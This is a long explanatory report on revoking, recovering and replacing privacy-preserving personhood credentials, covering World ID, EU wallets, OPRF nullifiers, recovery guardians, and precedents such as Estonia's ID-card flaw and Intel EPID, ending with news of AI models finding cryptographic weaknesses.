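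A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), includes a way to use documents people already have. Alice's browser would prove in zero knowledge that she holds a valid digital document from one of several accepted issuers, without revealing which issuer. It would also send a nullifier computed from a secret in the document and the current epoch. Unlike the nullifiers described earlier, this one doesn't depend on the service. Porcelli objects that it would therefore either identify Alice across sites or restrict her to one site per epoch. Schlesinger and colleagues say that their protocols are not final and that some may be removed.

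### Age checks and single-use copies

The EU's age-verification app already works much like Porcelli's system, but it certifies only one fact. A provider checks Alice's age once and gives her app a batch of signed statements that she is above a certain age. She shows each plain statement to only one site, and the sites don't have to register. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year. The app doesn't limit how many accounts a person can open, so it can't serve as proof of personhood by itself.

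The main technical difference is that the provider sees every statement it signs, so it can recognise one that a site sends back, as it can with other single-use copies. The app also supports zero-knowledge proofs. These are the preferred method, and Alice can reuse them until they expire.

EU wallets are also due to use single-use copies of the PID. According to slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, this makes extra work for issuers and requires wallets to have a separate key for each copy, which is expensive if they keep the keys in secure hardware on a server.

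Cryptographers already knew that a dishonest issuer could trace people through the copies, but this seemed to require storing everything it signed and exchanging data with the websites, which someone would probably notice. *Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) showed that an issuer can do it much more discreetly by departing slightly from the rules when it creates the copies, in a way that holders can't detect. Any website that has a short secret key can then work out whose copy it has received, without asking the issuer or searching a database.

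Burmeister and colleagues found several such attacks on the type of signature the wallets use, and they suggest low-overhead changes that provably counter them. Until wallets adopt such changes, holders have to trust the issuer to follow the rules, because they can't detect violations by examining their copies.

Blind RSA signatures give the issuer far less opportunity to mark tokens. Alice's browser chooses the token, and only one signature fits it. In the example above, 8 is the only number below 33 whose cube leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, so the issuer cannot hide a mark in the signature. It could still mark people by using a different key for each of them, so Porcelli has browsers check the key against a public list.

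Governments may nevertheless prefer single-use copies. Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) argue that authorities could reject stronger anonymity because it would make credential lending impossible to detect.

### EU wallets in December 2026

The Clear Human Web depends on wallets that most Europeans can't yet get. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide one. In early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. By September three countries had delivered one, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that the other 24 would miss the deadline.

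On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why his assessment sounds worse than the September count. Germany had planned to start on 2 January 2027, but *Starttermin der deutschen Eudi-Wallet 2027 in Gefahr* (2026) reported in June that the date was in doubt.

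The specifications for zero-knowledge proofs are further along than the wallets. The Commission published two, TS13 and TS14, in early 2026. TS13 uses a method called Longfellow, which can prove on a phone in under a second that a document is valid, unexpired and not revoked. Issuers don't have to change how they sign documents, which avoids one of the main obstacles to anonymous credentials in Europe.

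Neither specification covers pseudonyms, however, so a site couldn't use these proofs alone to tell whether a person had already opened an account. The published version of Longfellow also has to reveal at least one detail from the document. When Porcelli last checked, at the end of October, the EU reference wallet's software library offered Longfellow proofs as an option, but the reference app did not have them turned on.

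## Replacing a lost or stolen credential

Stolen tokens expire by themselves, but if a thief takes Alice's phone, her issuer has to cancel the long-lived credential on it and give her a new one. Cancelling is easier, because the issuer only has to make one key stop working. To replace the credential, it also has to decide whether the forum and the marketplace should still recognise her. If they should, some value behind her credential must stay the same when the key changes, and anyone who learns it may be able to trace her permanently.

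### When a new key makes a new person

If Alice's pseudonym at each service *c* is *F*(*s*, *c*), as in the earlier example, replacing her secret key *s* changes all her pseudonyms. At the marketplace, she loses her ratings and unfinished sales. If she kept a copy of the old key, she could use it to prove that the old pseudonym was hers, but the thief could give the same proof with the stolen key.

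Dishonest holders can replace their keys to sell again after a ban or to vote again in the same poll.

World's credential, World ID, had this weakness before April 2026. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes the older design, in which a holder proved knowledge of a single private key and had a different nullifier for each application and action. Version 2.0 added a way to replace a lost or stolen ID. Worldcoin's *World ID Reset* explains that the holder returns to an Orb for another scan, World invalidates the old ID, and the holder gets a new one. A holder can do this at most once every 14 days. According to WorldDAO, the issuer keeps each holder's public key on record, which is presumably how it finds the ID to cancel when it recognises somebody's eyes.

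Worldcoin warns developers that a person who resets an ID "will appear as a new user". It recommends that services offer a second way to sign in, such as an email address or phone number, so that people can link the new ID to their old account. However, services can also use an email address to match their records, and a thief who has Alice's unlocked phone can probably read her email.

Second sign-ins don't stop people who want to pass as new users. If a vote is open for 30 days, someone could vote on the first day, reset and vote again, then reset and vote on days 14 and 28, casting four votes in total. Worldcoin recommends asking for a fresh proof at regular intervals. In its example, a social network makes people renew a "verified" badge every 30 days. Someone who resets can get a badge for a second account immediately, but can renew only one of the two when the period ends. This helps,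 but a person who returned to an Orb to reset every two weeks would still collect about three badges per period on average.

WorldDAO's *World ID* suggests a stricter rule for votes, admitting only people whose latest recovery came before voting opened. Nobody can then vote twice by resetting, but anyone who replaces a stolen ID during the vote loses the chance to take part. WorldDAO accepts that resets limit any use that needs long-lasting nullifiers, such as building a reputation or giving each person a single reward.

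### When the pseudonym never changes

The issuer could instead base the pseudonyms on something that outlasts the phone, such as a national identity number *p* that Alice keeps for life. Her pseudonym at service *c* is then *F*(*p*, *c*), whichever phone she uses. She keeps her ratings, banned sellers stay banned, and nobody gets a second vote by replacing a phone.

Anyone who learns *p* can compute her pseudonym at every service, and she can't get another number. *p* may also be easy to guess. If identity numbers have nine digits, there are a billion of them, and a computer that tries a million per second can find the number behind any pseudonym in at most 17 minutes. If knowing *p* were also enough to make proofs, whoever found it could impersonate her for life.

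A permanent pseudonym also stays linked to whatever the thief did with it. If the thief voted before Alice reported the theft, she can't vote with her replacement credential, because her nullifier is already on the list. If the thief was banned for cheating buyers, the ban still applies to Alice, and she has to persuade the marketplace that somebody else was using her account.

A server can stop outsiders from guessing by mixing its own secret into the calculation. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that such a server sees each user's identity document and can link it to that user's blockchain address. The post proposes that the user and the server do the calculation jointly, so that the server never sees the document.

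In some designs, people enrol with a permanent document, but everything afterwards depends on a secret that can't be replaced. IPTF's *Resilient Plural Identity* describes a prototype in which each passport, or other source of identity, yields a single tag that prevents a second enrolment. The nullifiers are derived from a secret on the holder's phone. If Alice loses that secret, her tag still counts as used, so she can't enrol again. A thief who has it can work out every nullifier she has shown, and the prototype has no way to revoke her entry. Until it adds revocation and a procedure for clearing used tags, IPTF recommends that people split the secret among several trusted devices.

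Self, which builds credentials from passports, has a similar problem. Users can't change or recover their secrets, which zkSecurity's *Audit of Self* lists as a known limitation, although Self plans to add recovery. Anyone who has scanned a person's passport can also register it before its owner does.

These problems are easier to manage if one value determines Alice's pseudonyms and a separate key authorises their use. The issuer can then replace the key without changing the pseudonyms.

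### Accounts in World ID 4.0

World took this approach in version 4.0, which it presented on 17 April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes the change as a move from a credential tied to one device to an account that people can use on several. Each account is a numbered entry in a public registry. According to docs.rs' *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0*, part of World's code documentation, a holder can sign a request with a key to add another key, swap one for another, or remove one. The account number stays the same.

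Suppose Alice has account 7,301 and keys on her phone and her tablet. If somebody steals the phone, she uses the tablet to remove the phone's key from the registry. She doesn't need a new scan, and her nullifiers stay the same because they depend on the account number.

Account numbers are easy to guess, so World can't let phones compute nullifiers from account numbers alone. Instead, a phone computes each nullifier with a group of servers, using an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). The servers contribute a secret key without seeing the number they apply it to.

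Here is how this works with small numbers. Suppose that Alice's account number and her current action at the forum hash to 4, and that the servers' secret key for the forum is 3. The nullifier is 4^3 mod 23 = 18. To get it without revealing the 4, her phone picks a random number, 2, and sends

4^2 mod 23 = 16.

The servers apply their key and return 16^3 mod 23 = 2. The phone then removes its disguise by raising this to the power 6:

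2^6 mod 23 = 18.

Raising a number to the power 2 and then to the power 6 is the same as raising it to the power 12, which gives any of these numbers back unchanged, so the power 6 undoes the power 2. With realistically large numbers, the servers can't work out the 4 from the 16.

No server has to know the whole key. One could hold 5 and another 9, since 5 + 9 = 14 has the same effect as 3 in this example. The servers would compute 16^5 mod 23 = 6 and 16^9 mod 23 = 8, and multiplying these results gives 48 mod 23 = 2, as before. IPTF reports that the company TACEO runs such a service on 13 servers around the world. World's code uses TACEO's OPRF software.

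According to docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.9.0*, to get an answer from the servers, the phone must send a zero-knowledge proof that authenticates the user against a recent version of the registry, and normally also a request signed by the service. The servers reject expired requests and ones they have already seen. Once Alice has removed the stolen key and the servers no longer accept older versions of the registry, the thief can't get any more nullifiers. In the older design, a thief with her key could go on computing them for ever without the servers. The servers can see which service each request is for and when it arrives, but not which account it comes from.

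### One-time nullifiers and sessions

docs.rs' *Crate world_id_primitives* defines a nullifier in version 4.0 as a one-time identifier that depends on the user, the service and the action. If the forum holds two polls, Alice has one nullifier for each. The forum can detect a second vote in either poll, but it can't match her votes across the two. A one-time value is no use as a lasting pseudonym, however, so World provides sessions for services that want to recognise people when they return.

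When Alice first opens a session at the forum, her phone picks a random seed *t*. With the servers' help it computes a secret value *r*, and from this a value *C* for the forum to keep:

*r* = *G*(*k*, *a*, *t*) and *C* = *H*(*a*, *r*).

Here *a* is her account number, *k* is the servers' key for the forum, *G* is the OPRF and *H* is a one-way function. The forum stores *C* and *t*. When she comes back, the forum sends her *t*, her phone requests *r* from the servers again, and the phone proves in zero knowledge that her account number and *r* produce *C*. The forum learns that the same account has returned, but not the account number.

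None of these values depends on the key in Alice's phone. After a theft, her tablet or a new phone can recompute *r* and continue the session, even if she has no backup of the old phone's data. But the thief can do the same with the stolen key until Alice removes that key.

A session doesn't show that Alice has only one account at the forum. She can open as many sessions as she likes by picking new seeds, and each gives a different *C*. The forum therefore also needs a one-time nullifier for an action such as "register". A banned member who opens a new session still has the same nullifier for "register", so the forum can reject it. Replacing a key doesn't let the member evade the ban either, because the account number stays the same.

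The account number and the servers' keys now have to last. If enough servers combined their shares, they could quickly compute the forum nullifiers of all 18 million accounts and compare them with the forum's records. They could do the same for the marketplace and match Alice's activity at both. They would know her only as 7,301, but other people may be able to connect that number with her name. docs.rs warns that anyone who sees certain signatures she makes when changing her recovery arrangements can use the public registry to find her account number, and it advises showing those signatures only to trusted parties.

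If the servers' key leaks, they can't simply replace it. As IPTF notes in its general guidance on OPRFs, a new key normally changes the outputs. Every holder would then look new to every service at once, as after a reset in version 2.0.

If Alice loses all her keys, she needs a recovery agent, an outside party she has authorised to add a new key to her account. Coinlive, which reported the upgrade, describes the agent as optional. If she has neither an agent nor a usable backup, she presumably has to start again with a new account, which brings back the problem of changed pseudonyms.

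### Recreating the old key

*SyRA (2025)*, short for Sybil-Resilient Anonymous signatures, gives a person who has lost a key the same one again. A group of issuers turns an existing identifier, such as a national identity number, into a secret key from which the holder can make a separate pseudonym for every service. docs.rs' *syra 0.2.0* documents a fast version of the scheme that has no security proof yet, in which the key is

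*u* = *g*^(1/(*k* + *s*)).

Here *g* is public, *k* is the issuers' secret and *s* is the person's identity number. If *g* = 4, *k* = 3 and Alice's *s* is 6, the exponent is 1/9. In the earlier example's arithmetic, this equals 5, because 9 × 5 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Alice's key is therefore 4^5 mod 23 = 12. If Bob's identity number is 2, his key is 13.

When Alice loses her phone, she proves her identity to the issuers again and receives the key 12 again, which restores all her pseudonyms. The issuers don't have to remember that she enrolled before, because a second request can only produce the same key. IACR (2024), the cryptographers' association that announced the work, presents this as an important feature of the scheme.

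Giving Alice another copy of her key, 12, works well if nobody else can get to her lost phone. If somebody stole it, the thief has 12 too, and blocking 12 would also block Alice. The issuers could change *k*, but then everybody would get a new key and new pseudonyms, so the formula provides no way to revoke one stolen key. Whoever steals a key can also recognise its holder's pseudonyms at every service, and enough issuers acting together could recognise the pseudonyms of anyone whose identity number they can guess.

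### Refusing a second enrolment

*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) uses an OPRF differently. Its registry starts from a credential in which an issuer, such as a government, certifies a stable identifier for the holder. Alice's phone disguises the identifier, and a zero-knowledge proof authorises a group of servers to apply their key to it. A second proof shows that the servers calculated correctly and ties the resulting nullifier to her blockchain wallet. A program on the blockchain then records the nullifier and rejects any later attempt to register it.

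Vozda and colleagues built a prototype with three servers, all running locally. Making the proofs took about 65 seconds on one thread of a desktop computer. That is tolerable for something people do once but would be a nuisance at every login.

Vozda and colleagues promise one account per person only if the identifier and the servers' key stay the same. They also require issuers to coordinate, since someone with different identifiers from two governments could otherwise register twice. The design keeps identities confidential from the public and from any group of servers too small to use the key, but it doesn't protect people from an issuer that probes its own identifiers. Such an issuer could presumably make itself a credential containing Alice's identifier, obtain her nullifier and find her wallet in the registry. This nullifier is also the same everywhere, unlike a service pseudonym, so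 services that rely on the registry directly could match her by her wallet.

The design checks a credential's status at enrolment, so an issuer can revoke a credential to stop anyone from enrolling with it. This check doesn't help a user replace a stolen wallet. If Alice gets a new credential with the same identifier and tries to register a new wallet, she produces the same nullifier, and the registry treats her registration as a second enrolment attempt. To let her back in, the design would need a way to move a nullifier from one wallet to another, and someone would have to decide who may request the move.

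*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, by Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), is more general. It combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials that people issue to each other as evidence of reputation and real-world dealings. The paper defines security goals, including Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts, and gives efficient constructions that meet them. It doesn't name revocation or reissue as goals, so its unlinkability guarantee alone doesn't determine what should stay the same when a holder gets a new key, or who could then connect the old pseudonyms with the new ones.

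Relationship credentials would make replacement more complicated. If Alice's friends issued these credentials to her old key, she would have to ask each friend for a new one, and the requests together might reveal that the old and new keys belong to the same person. If her friends issued them to a permanent value instead, she could keep them, but that value would need the same protection as an identity number.

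### Recovery as a way in

Every recovery method lets someone without the current key take control of a credential. An attacker who can deceive, bribe or threaten whoever approves the recovery therefore doesn't need to steal the key.

WorldDAO lists four ways to recover a credential. The holder can restore a backup, get help from friends and family, have the issuer restore access to the old credential, or have the issuer cancel it and issue another. After a theft, restoring the old credential isn't enough, because the thief still has a working copy.

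Backups create another target for attackers. Tools for Humanity's *Advanced Topics* explains that World's app encrypts the holder's backup, which can be opened only with a "main factor", such as a passkey, an account with another company, or a key in Apple's iCloud Keychain. Anyone who takes over one of these may be able to restore Alice's keys on another phone. The app's routine syncing uses a weaker key that can't download the backup. But anyone who has an authorised device can remove all the main factors, which deletes the backup, so a thief with Alice's unlocked phone could perhaps delete it before she can use it.

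A holder who can no longer open the backup but still has the original phone can use a key on the phone to delete the backup and create a new one. The holder keeps the same World ID because the root key is still on the phone, so this method doesn't work if the phone is also lost or stolen.

World ID 4.0 protects the choice of recovery agent by requiring the holder to sign a request for any change and then wait before it can take effect. WalletKit's *feat* (2026), an update to World's wallet code, sets the wait at 14 days. The holder can cancel the change during that time, and afterwards anyone can complete it without a signature.

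Suppose the thief has Alice's only phone and asks to replace her agent with an accomplice. For the next 14 days, her existing agent can still put a new key on her account, and she can use that key to cancel the request and remove the stolen key. If she doesn't cancel the request in time, perhaps because she is in hospital, the accomplice becomes her agent and can take over the account even after she has removed the stolen key.

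It also does not protect against a dishonest agent. The agent's signature authorises a new key, so an agent could put its own key on Alice's account and use her World ID. The documented 14-day wait applies to replacing the agent, not to a recovery that the current agent signs.

Holders can reduce this risk by dividing the power among several people or organisations. IPTF describes a scheme in which a holder names *N* guardians and any *M* of them can propose a new key, which takes effect after a delay unless the holder cancels it. Suppose Alice names five friends, each with a 90% chance of being reachable and a 5% chance of betraying her. If these chances are independent and three friends must agree, she can recover 99.1% of the time, and the risk of a takeover is about one in 860. If four must agree, the takeover risk falls to about one in 33,000, but she fails to recover 8% of the time.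 In practice the chances are not independent, since friends can talk to each other. IPTF notes that a zero-knowledge proof can keep the list of guardians off the public record, making it harder for an attacker to identify them.

Guardians can also abuse the delay. In *Guardians could prevent account recovery*, the security firm Zellic discusses a recovery program in which a new request replaced any pending request. Colluding guardians could presumably keep restarting the delay so that an honest recovery never finished. The developers changed the program so that a new request can't replace a pending one. Zellic notes that either rule can cause problems in unlikely cases. A false request that arrives first might now hold up a genuine one.

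The right length for a recovery delay depends on what the owner loses by waiting. Polygon's *Timed recovery technical* describes a crypto wallet that makes anyone who recovers it with a written 24-word phrase wait 30 days. The request is publicly visible throughout, which prevents a silent, instant takeover. A month's delay may be acceptable for savings, but it is harder to go that long without a personhood credential needed for everyday logins, and a thief who still has a working key can keep using it while the owner waits.

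World ID Reset relies on biometrics instead of an agent. WorldDAO's *Operations* proposes that victims of identity theft should be able to reset an ID at an Orb using only their biometrics. That helps someone who has lost everything else, and it makes stolen or purchased IDs less valuable. But an attacker could cancel Alice's ID and receive the replacement by getting an artificial copy of her iris past the Orb's live-presence check, or by bringing her to an Orb under threat and keeping the phone. She would then have to wait out the 14-day limit on resets before she could reset the ID again.

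Other systems that limit how often a key may change have the same drawback. *Privacy-Preserving Sybil Resistance via MPC-TLS and Semaphore Proofs*, a proposal on the Ethereum research forum, lets people prove personhood through their existing accounts on other websites. According to the proposal, revocation still needs work. One suggestion is to allow each web account a new key only periodically, perhaps once a month, to stop people from voting twice by changing keys. Another is to make each verification expire.

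If a thief breaks into Alice's web account after she has registered it, the thief can't replace her key until the verification expires, which gives her time to regain control of the account. But if the thief breaks in before she registers, the thief can register the account and pass as a person, and Alice has to wait for that verification to expire. The designers apply the same rule to lost keys, so someone who loses a key on the second day of the month may have to wait about four weeks to prove personhood again.

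## When a device, an issuer or the cryptography fails

Recovery agents and waiting periods help one holder at a time. A flaw in a common chip, or the misuse of an issuer's signing key, can put hundreds of thousands of credentials in doubt on the same day, and most of them will belong to honest people. The issuer then has to work out which credentials depend on the part that failed and decide how many honest holders it will lock out to stop a few dishonest ones.

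### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use the chip on their identity card to log in to public services and make legally binding signatures. On 30 August 2017, researchers told the country's Information System Authority (RIA) that the chip, made by Infineon, generated weak keys. Anyone with a card's public key and enough computing power could have worked out its private key and impersonated the holder. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) says the flaw affected around 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

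The researchers planned to publish their work at the end of October, which gave Estonia two months. Revoking the cards immediately would have disrupted health care, taxes, payments and work between government offices, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 closely involved experts. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company that worked on the solution, estimates in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that making new cards would have taken at least a year.

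The flaw affected only RSA keys, whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The same chip could also use elliptic curves, which rely on different mathematics. Developers therefore wrote an update that made each card generate a new elliptic-curve key and gave the card a new certificate. Holders could install the update at home with a card reader or at a police service point.

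Estonia could do this quickly because it had updated cards remotely before. According to University of Tartu course material, earlier in 2017 it had replaced certificates that used an outdated hash function. Much of the software that had to accept the new keys already supported elliptic curves, because a phone-based alternative to the card had switched to them some years earlier. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) adds that the crisis would have been much worse if the card's firmware had contained only one cryptographic library.

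RIA released the update on 25 October, eight weeks after the warning. The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November, when only about 40,000 people had updated theirs, according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017). A suspended card did not work online until its holder updated it. Other affected countries revoked their certificates because they could not suspend them.

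The update system could not cope with so many cards at once, so about 35,000 priority users, such as doctors and officials, went first (ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017)). Some 18,000 cards were too old for remote updates, and officials expected about 10% of the other remote updates to fail. They had not found these problems sooner because they had no time for the usual tests, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*. By late December the update had left about 1,200 cards unusable, as RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017) reports. Updated cards also could not sign files in one older format, so some online services had to change (ID.ee's *Updates for ID-card Security Risk in November 2017* (2017)).

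Five weeks after the suspension, holders had updated 327,000 cards, or 43%. By 28 March 2018 the total was 471,000, including 339,000 updated remotely, according to RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018). On 1 April the government revoked the remaining cards, nearly 300,000. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) says that most of these had not been used online for a year, and that holders had updated 95% of the cards in active use. RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

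A personhood issuer could do much of this. However, the Estonian police emailed the 18,000 people who had to visit in person about their cards, and a personhood issuer might not have its holders' email addresses. As with any renewal, it would also have to verify holders using something other than the weak key.

Estonia also publishes its cards' certificates, so outsiders can look for faults. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs analysed these certificates and found several flaws in how the manufacturer had handled keys. Researchers could check an issuer's public list of keys in the same way, but not if the issuer signs blindly and publishes no list.

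### Valid certificates for invented people

The EU's digital COVID certificate was a QR code that recorded a vaccination, a test or a recovery. Each country signed its own certificates, and the apps that checked them used a shared list of the countries' public keys. By October 2021, countries had issued more than 591 million. Late that month, certificates in the names of Adolf Hitler and cartoon characters appeared online, and official apps accepted the ones in Hitler's name.

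European officials concluded that somebody had misused access to the systems that issued certificates, and that the signing keys were safe, although many people had assumed that one was stolen. An app can't distinguish the two cases, because the false certificate carries a genuine signature in both. A country must withdraw a stolen key, because the thief can go on signing with it. If somebody has misused the issuing system instead, the country can close off the access and cancel the false certificates it knows about.

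Withdrawing a key would have cancelled the certificates of many honest holders. Suppose a country had signed 20 million certificates with one key, and 1,000 of them were false. Removing the key from the shared list would have cancelled all 20 million, and their holders would have needed new codes before they could travel or, in some countries, eat in a restaurant. If the country had divided the certificates evenly among 100 keys, removing one key would have cancelled 200,000.

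The authorities instead blocked the known fakes one at a time, which they could do because every certificate carried a unique identifier. The EU had no common system for sharing such blocks between countries until 2022. A personhood credential must not show services such an identifier, so its issuer would have to find the false credentials in its own records. Those records may be incomplete, as DigiNotar discovered after its break-in.

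### Keys taken from anonymous chips

Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is the closest precedent for an unlinkable credential whose key leaks. Intel used it with SGX, a processor feature that runs programs in a secure enclave and can prove to a remote service which program is running there.

Services could have tracked a computer if its processor had signed these proofs with its own visible key, so Intel put the processors into groups. Each processor had a different private key, but all the private keys in a group matched a single public key. A signature was a zero-knowledge proof of roughly the statement "I hold one of the private keys that Intel issued to this group". The service could check the signature with the group's public key but could not tell which processor had made it.

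If somebody extracts the key from one processor in a group of a million, any number of ordinary computers can use it to pretend to be running a program in an enclave. A service that receives 10,000 signatures can't tell whether they came from 10,000 honest processors or from one stolen key.

EPID supported three kinds of revocation. If the stolen key became public, Intel could list it, and services could recognise signatures made with it, much as in verifier-local revocation. If a service could show that a particular signature was fraudulent, Intel could list the signature, and every processor would have to prove that it had not produced that signature. If neither was possible, Intel could revoke the group, which would cut off 999,999 honest processors along with the stolen key. Intel could not use the first two methods against a thief who kept the key secret and made false statements that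 looked plausible.

Services could limit the damage by asking for signatures that gave each processor a lasting pseudonym. The 10,000 signatures from one stolen key would then have shared a single pseudonym. Nullifiers do this for personhood credentials, so a thief who extracts one holder's key can open only as many accounts at each service as the holder could. They don't help if the stolen key belongs to an issuer or an enrolment device, because the thief can give every invented person a new secret.

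A leaked key can also damage privacy. In one study, researchers recovered part of a processor's long-term EPID key and showed that a dishonest operator of the server that checks signatures could use that part to link the processor's signatures to each other.

Some faults in such hardware are permanent. Aumasson (2016), in *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice*, pointed out that Intel could patch the processor's internal code but not the parts built purely as circuits, such as the one that encrypts memory. Where a patch was possible, Intel gave the updated processors new keys and reported signatures made with the old keys as coming from an out-of-date group. Each service then decided whether to keep accepting those signatures.

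The 2022 study SGX.Fail examined how well this worked in two commercial products: Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions confidential, and PowerDVD, a program that plays copy-protected discs. Neither met its own security goals. For Secret Network, the researchers obtained a master key that could decrypt private transactions back to the network's launch. The study blames long update schedules and the need for people to install updates by hand. Rejecting every out-of-date processor would have locked out paying customers whose computers had no update yet, so the companies compromised on security.

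Intel closed its EPID service in 2025. The replacement gives each processor its own certificate, which makes a leaked key easier to revoke but loses the anonymity EPID was designed to provide.

### Withdrawing a batch

In World's white paper, WorldDAO proposes that World revoke the IDs issued through any Orb firmware version that proves insecure or any Orb operator that proves fraudulent. Real people who lost their IDs could verify again at an Orb. Revoking IDs this way requires World to know which firmware version and operator were behind each enrolment. WorldDAO also suggests publishing data about each Orb's activity, so that outsiders can spot unusual patterns and the project can decide which Orbs to inspect in person.

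These labels do little harm if the issuer keeps them private. The issuer can look up the affected keys, remove them from its list of valid keys and publish the new list. But if services can see a label, for instance because the issuer signs each batch with a different key, the holder is hidden only among people with the same label. If a share *q* of all *H* holders have Alice's label, she is one of *Hq* people. At a marketplace with *M* members, she can expect about *Mq* others to have it too.

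The table shows how quickly this group shrinks in a system with 18 million holders, if they are spread evenly across five firmware versions, 2,000 devices and 100 weeks of enrolment, and the marketplace has 10,000 members.

| Label that services can see | Holders who share it | Other members of the marketplace who share it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 million | All of them |
| Firmware version | 3.6 million | 2,000 |
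| Device | 9,000 | 5 |
| Device and week of enrolment | 90 | 0.05 |

With the last of these labels, a marketplace account that matches Alice's forum label is almost certainly hers, provided she uses both sites. The credential's zero-knowledge proofs would then do very little to protect her.

Alice's phone could instead prove that her label is not on a list of withdrawn labels, without revealing the label. That protects her until the issuer withdraws her batch. The smaller the batch, the more its withdrawal reveals about the people in it. If the batch is a single device, about five of the forum's 10,000 members fail their next check, and so do about five of the marketplace's. Anyone who compares the two sets of accounts has only a few candidates for each match. Withdrawing a whole firmware version would hide her among some 2,000 accounts at each site, but would also send 3.6 million people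 back to be scanned.

Removing an entire issuer is simpler. Each service, or whoever maintains its list of trusted issuers, deletes the issuer's key, and everyone who enrolled there has to enroll with another issuer. To deal with existing accounts, the service must have recorded which issuer vouched for each one. That record gives the service one more piece of information about each account holder, which reveals little if the issuer has millions of holders but a great deal if it serves a small country.

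Some designs, such as Mozilla's PACT, hide the issuer too. If one of PACT's anchors turns out to be dishonest, a moderator can refuse its new endorsements but can't tell which credentials already in use began with the anchor's earlier endorsements. Like Intel with an EPID group, the moderator would have to cancel everybody's credentials or leave the false ones in circulation.

### When the mathematics weakens

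Replacing a device or an issuer works only if the underlying cryptography is sound. Adler and colleagues based their case for personhood credentials on the belief that AI could not pass as a person offline or "bypass state-of-the-art cryptographic systems". They explained in 2024 that cryptography depends on problems such as factoring very large numbers, and that neither people nor AI systems knew how to solve some of them efficiently.

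AI models have since become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK result is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys within hours. The AES result is harder to check, and even a computer-verified proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

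On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported a day later that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

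On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered that some cryptographic methods in use online are weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, not in one company's software, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

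In their statement, the companies do not name the affected algorithms or explain how much easier they have become to break. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Their advice to adopt the post-quantum standards suggests that the affected algorithms are among those the standards replace, which include RSA and elliptic curves, but neither company has confirmed this. Nothing public shows that anyone can forge a personhood credential. Still, Adler and colleagues' premise is no longer safe as a general rule, and issuers should plan in case an algorithm they depend on fails.

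The harm from a broken algorithm depends on what it was protecting. Someone who could compute an issuer's private key from its public key could create credentials for people who don't exist, as if they had stolen the key, but the issuer would have no break-in to notice. An accumulator based on factoring would also fail, and revoked credentials could pass as valid again. An issuer can stop both kinds of fraud by switching to a new algorithm and rejecting the old one, but services would still have to find the false accounts already opened.

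Lost privacy is harder to repair. With verifier-local revocation, for example, anyone who learned to compute the secret behind the pairs that Alice leaves at each visit could link every pair that services have saved. Switching to a new algorithm wouldn't protect records that already exist. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). They could also collect credential records and link them if the cryptography is later broken. The blind signatures in Privacy Pass are safer in this respect, because breaking RSA would let people forge new tokens but not trace old ones to their holders.

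### Moving to new algorithms

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner. The NSA has also told the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to speed up. In its guidance, it asks them to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of which websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a deadline of 1 January for these networks and argues that readiness should be judged by whether an organisation can swap one algorithm for another.

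These plans cover government networks and the companies' own systems, not digital wallets or personhood credentials. But the advice about swapping algorithms applies to credentials too, and Estonia's experience supports it. The country could repair its cards in weeks because the chips already contained a second method. Cybernetica recommends choosing future identity systems whose algorithms can be replaced, including by ones not yet invented. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, which matters for any issuer that is buying scanners or relying on the security chips in people's phones.

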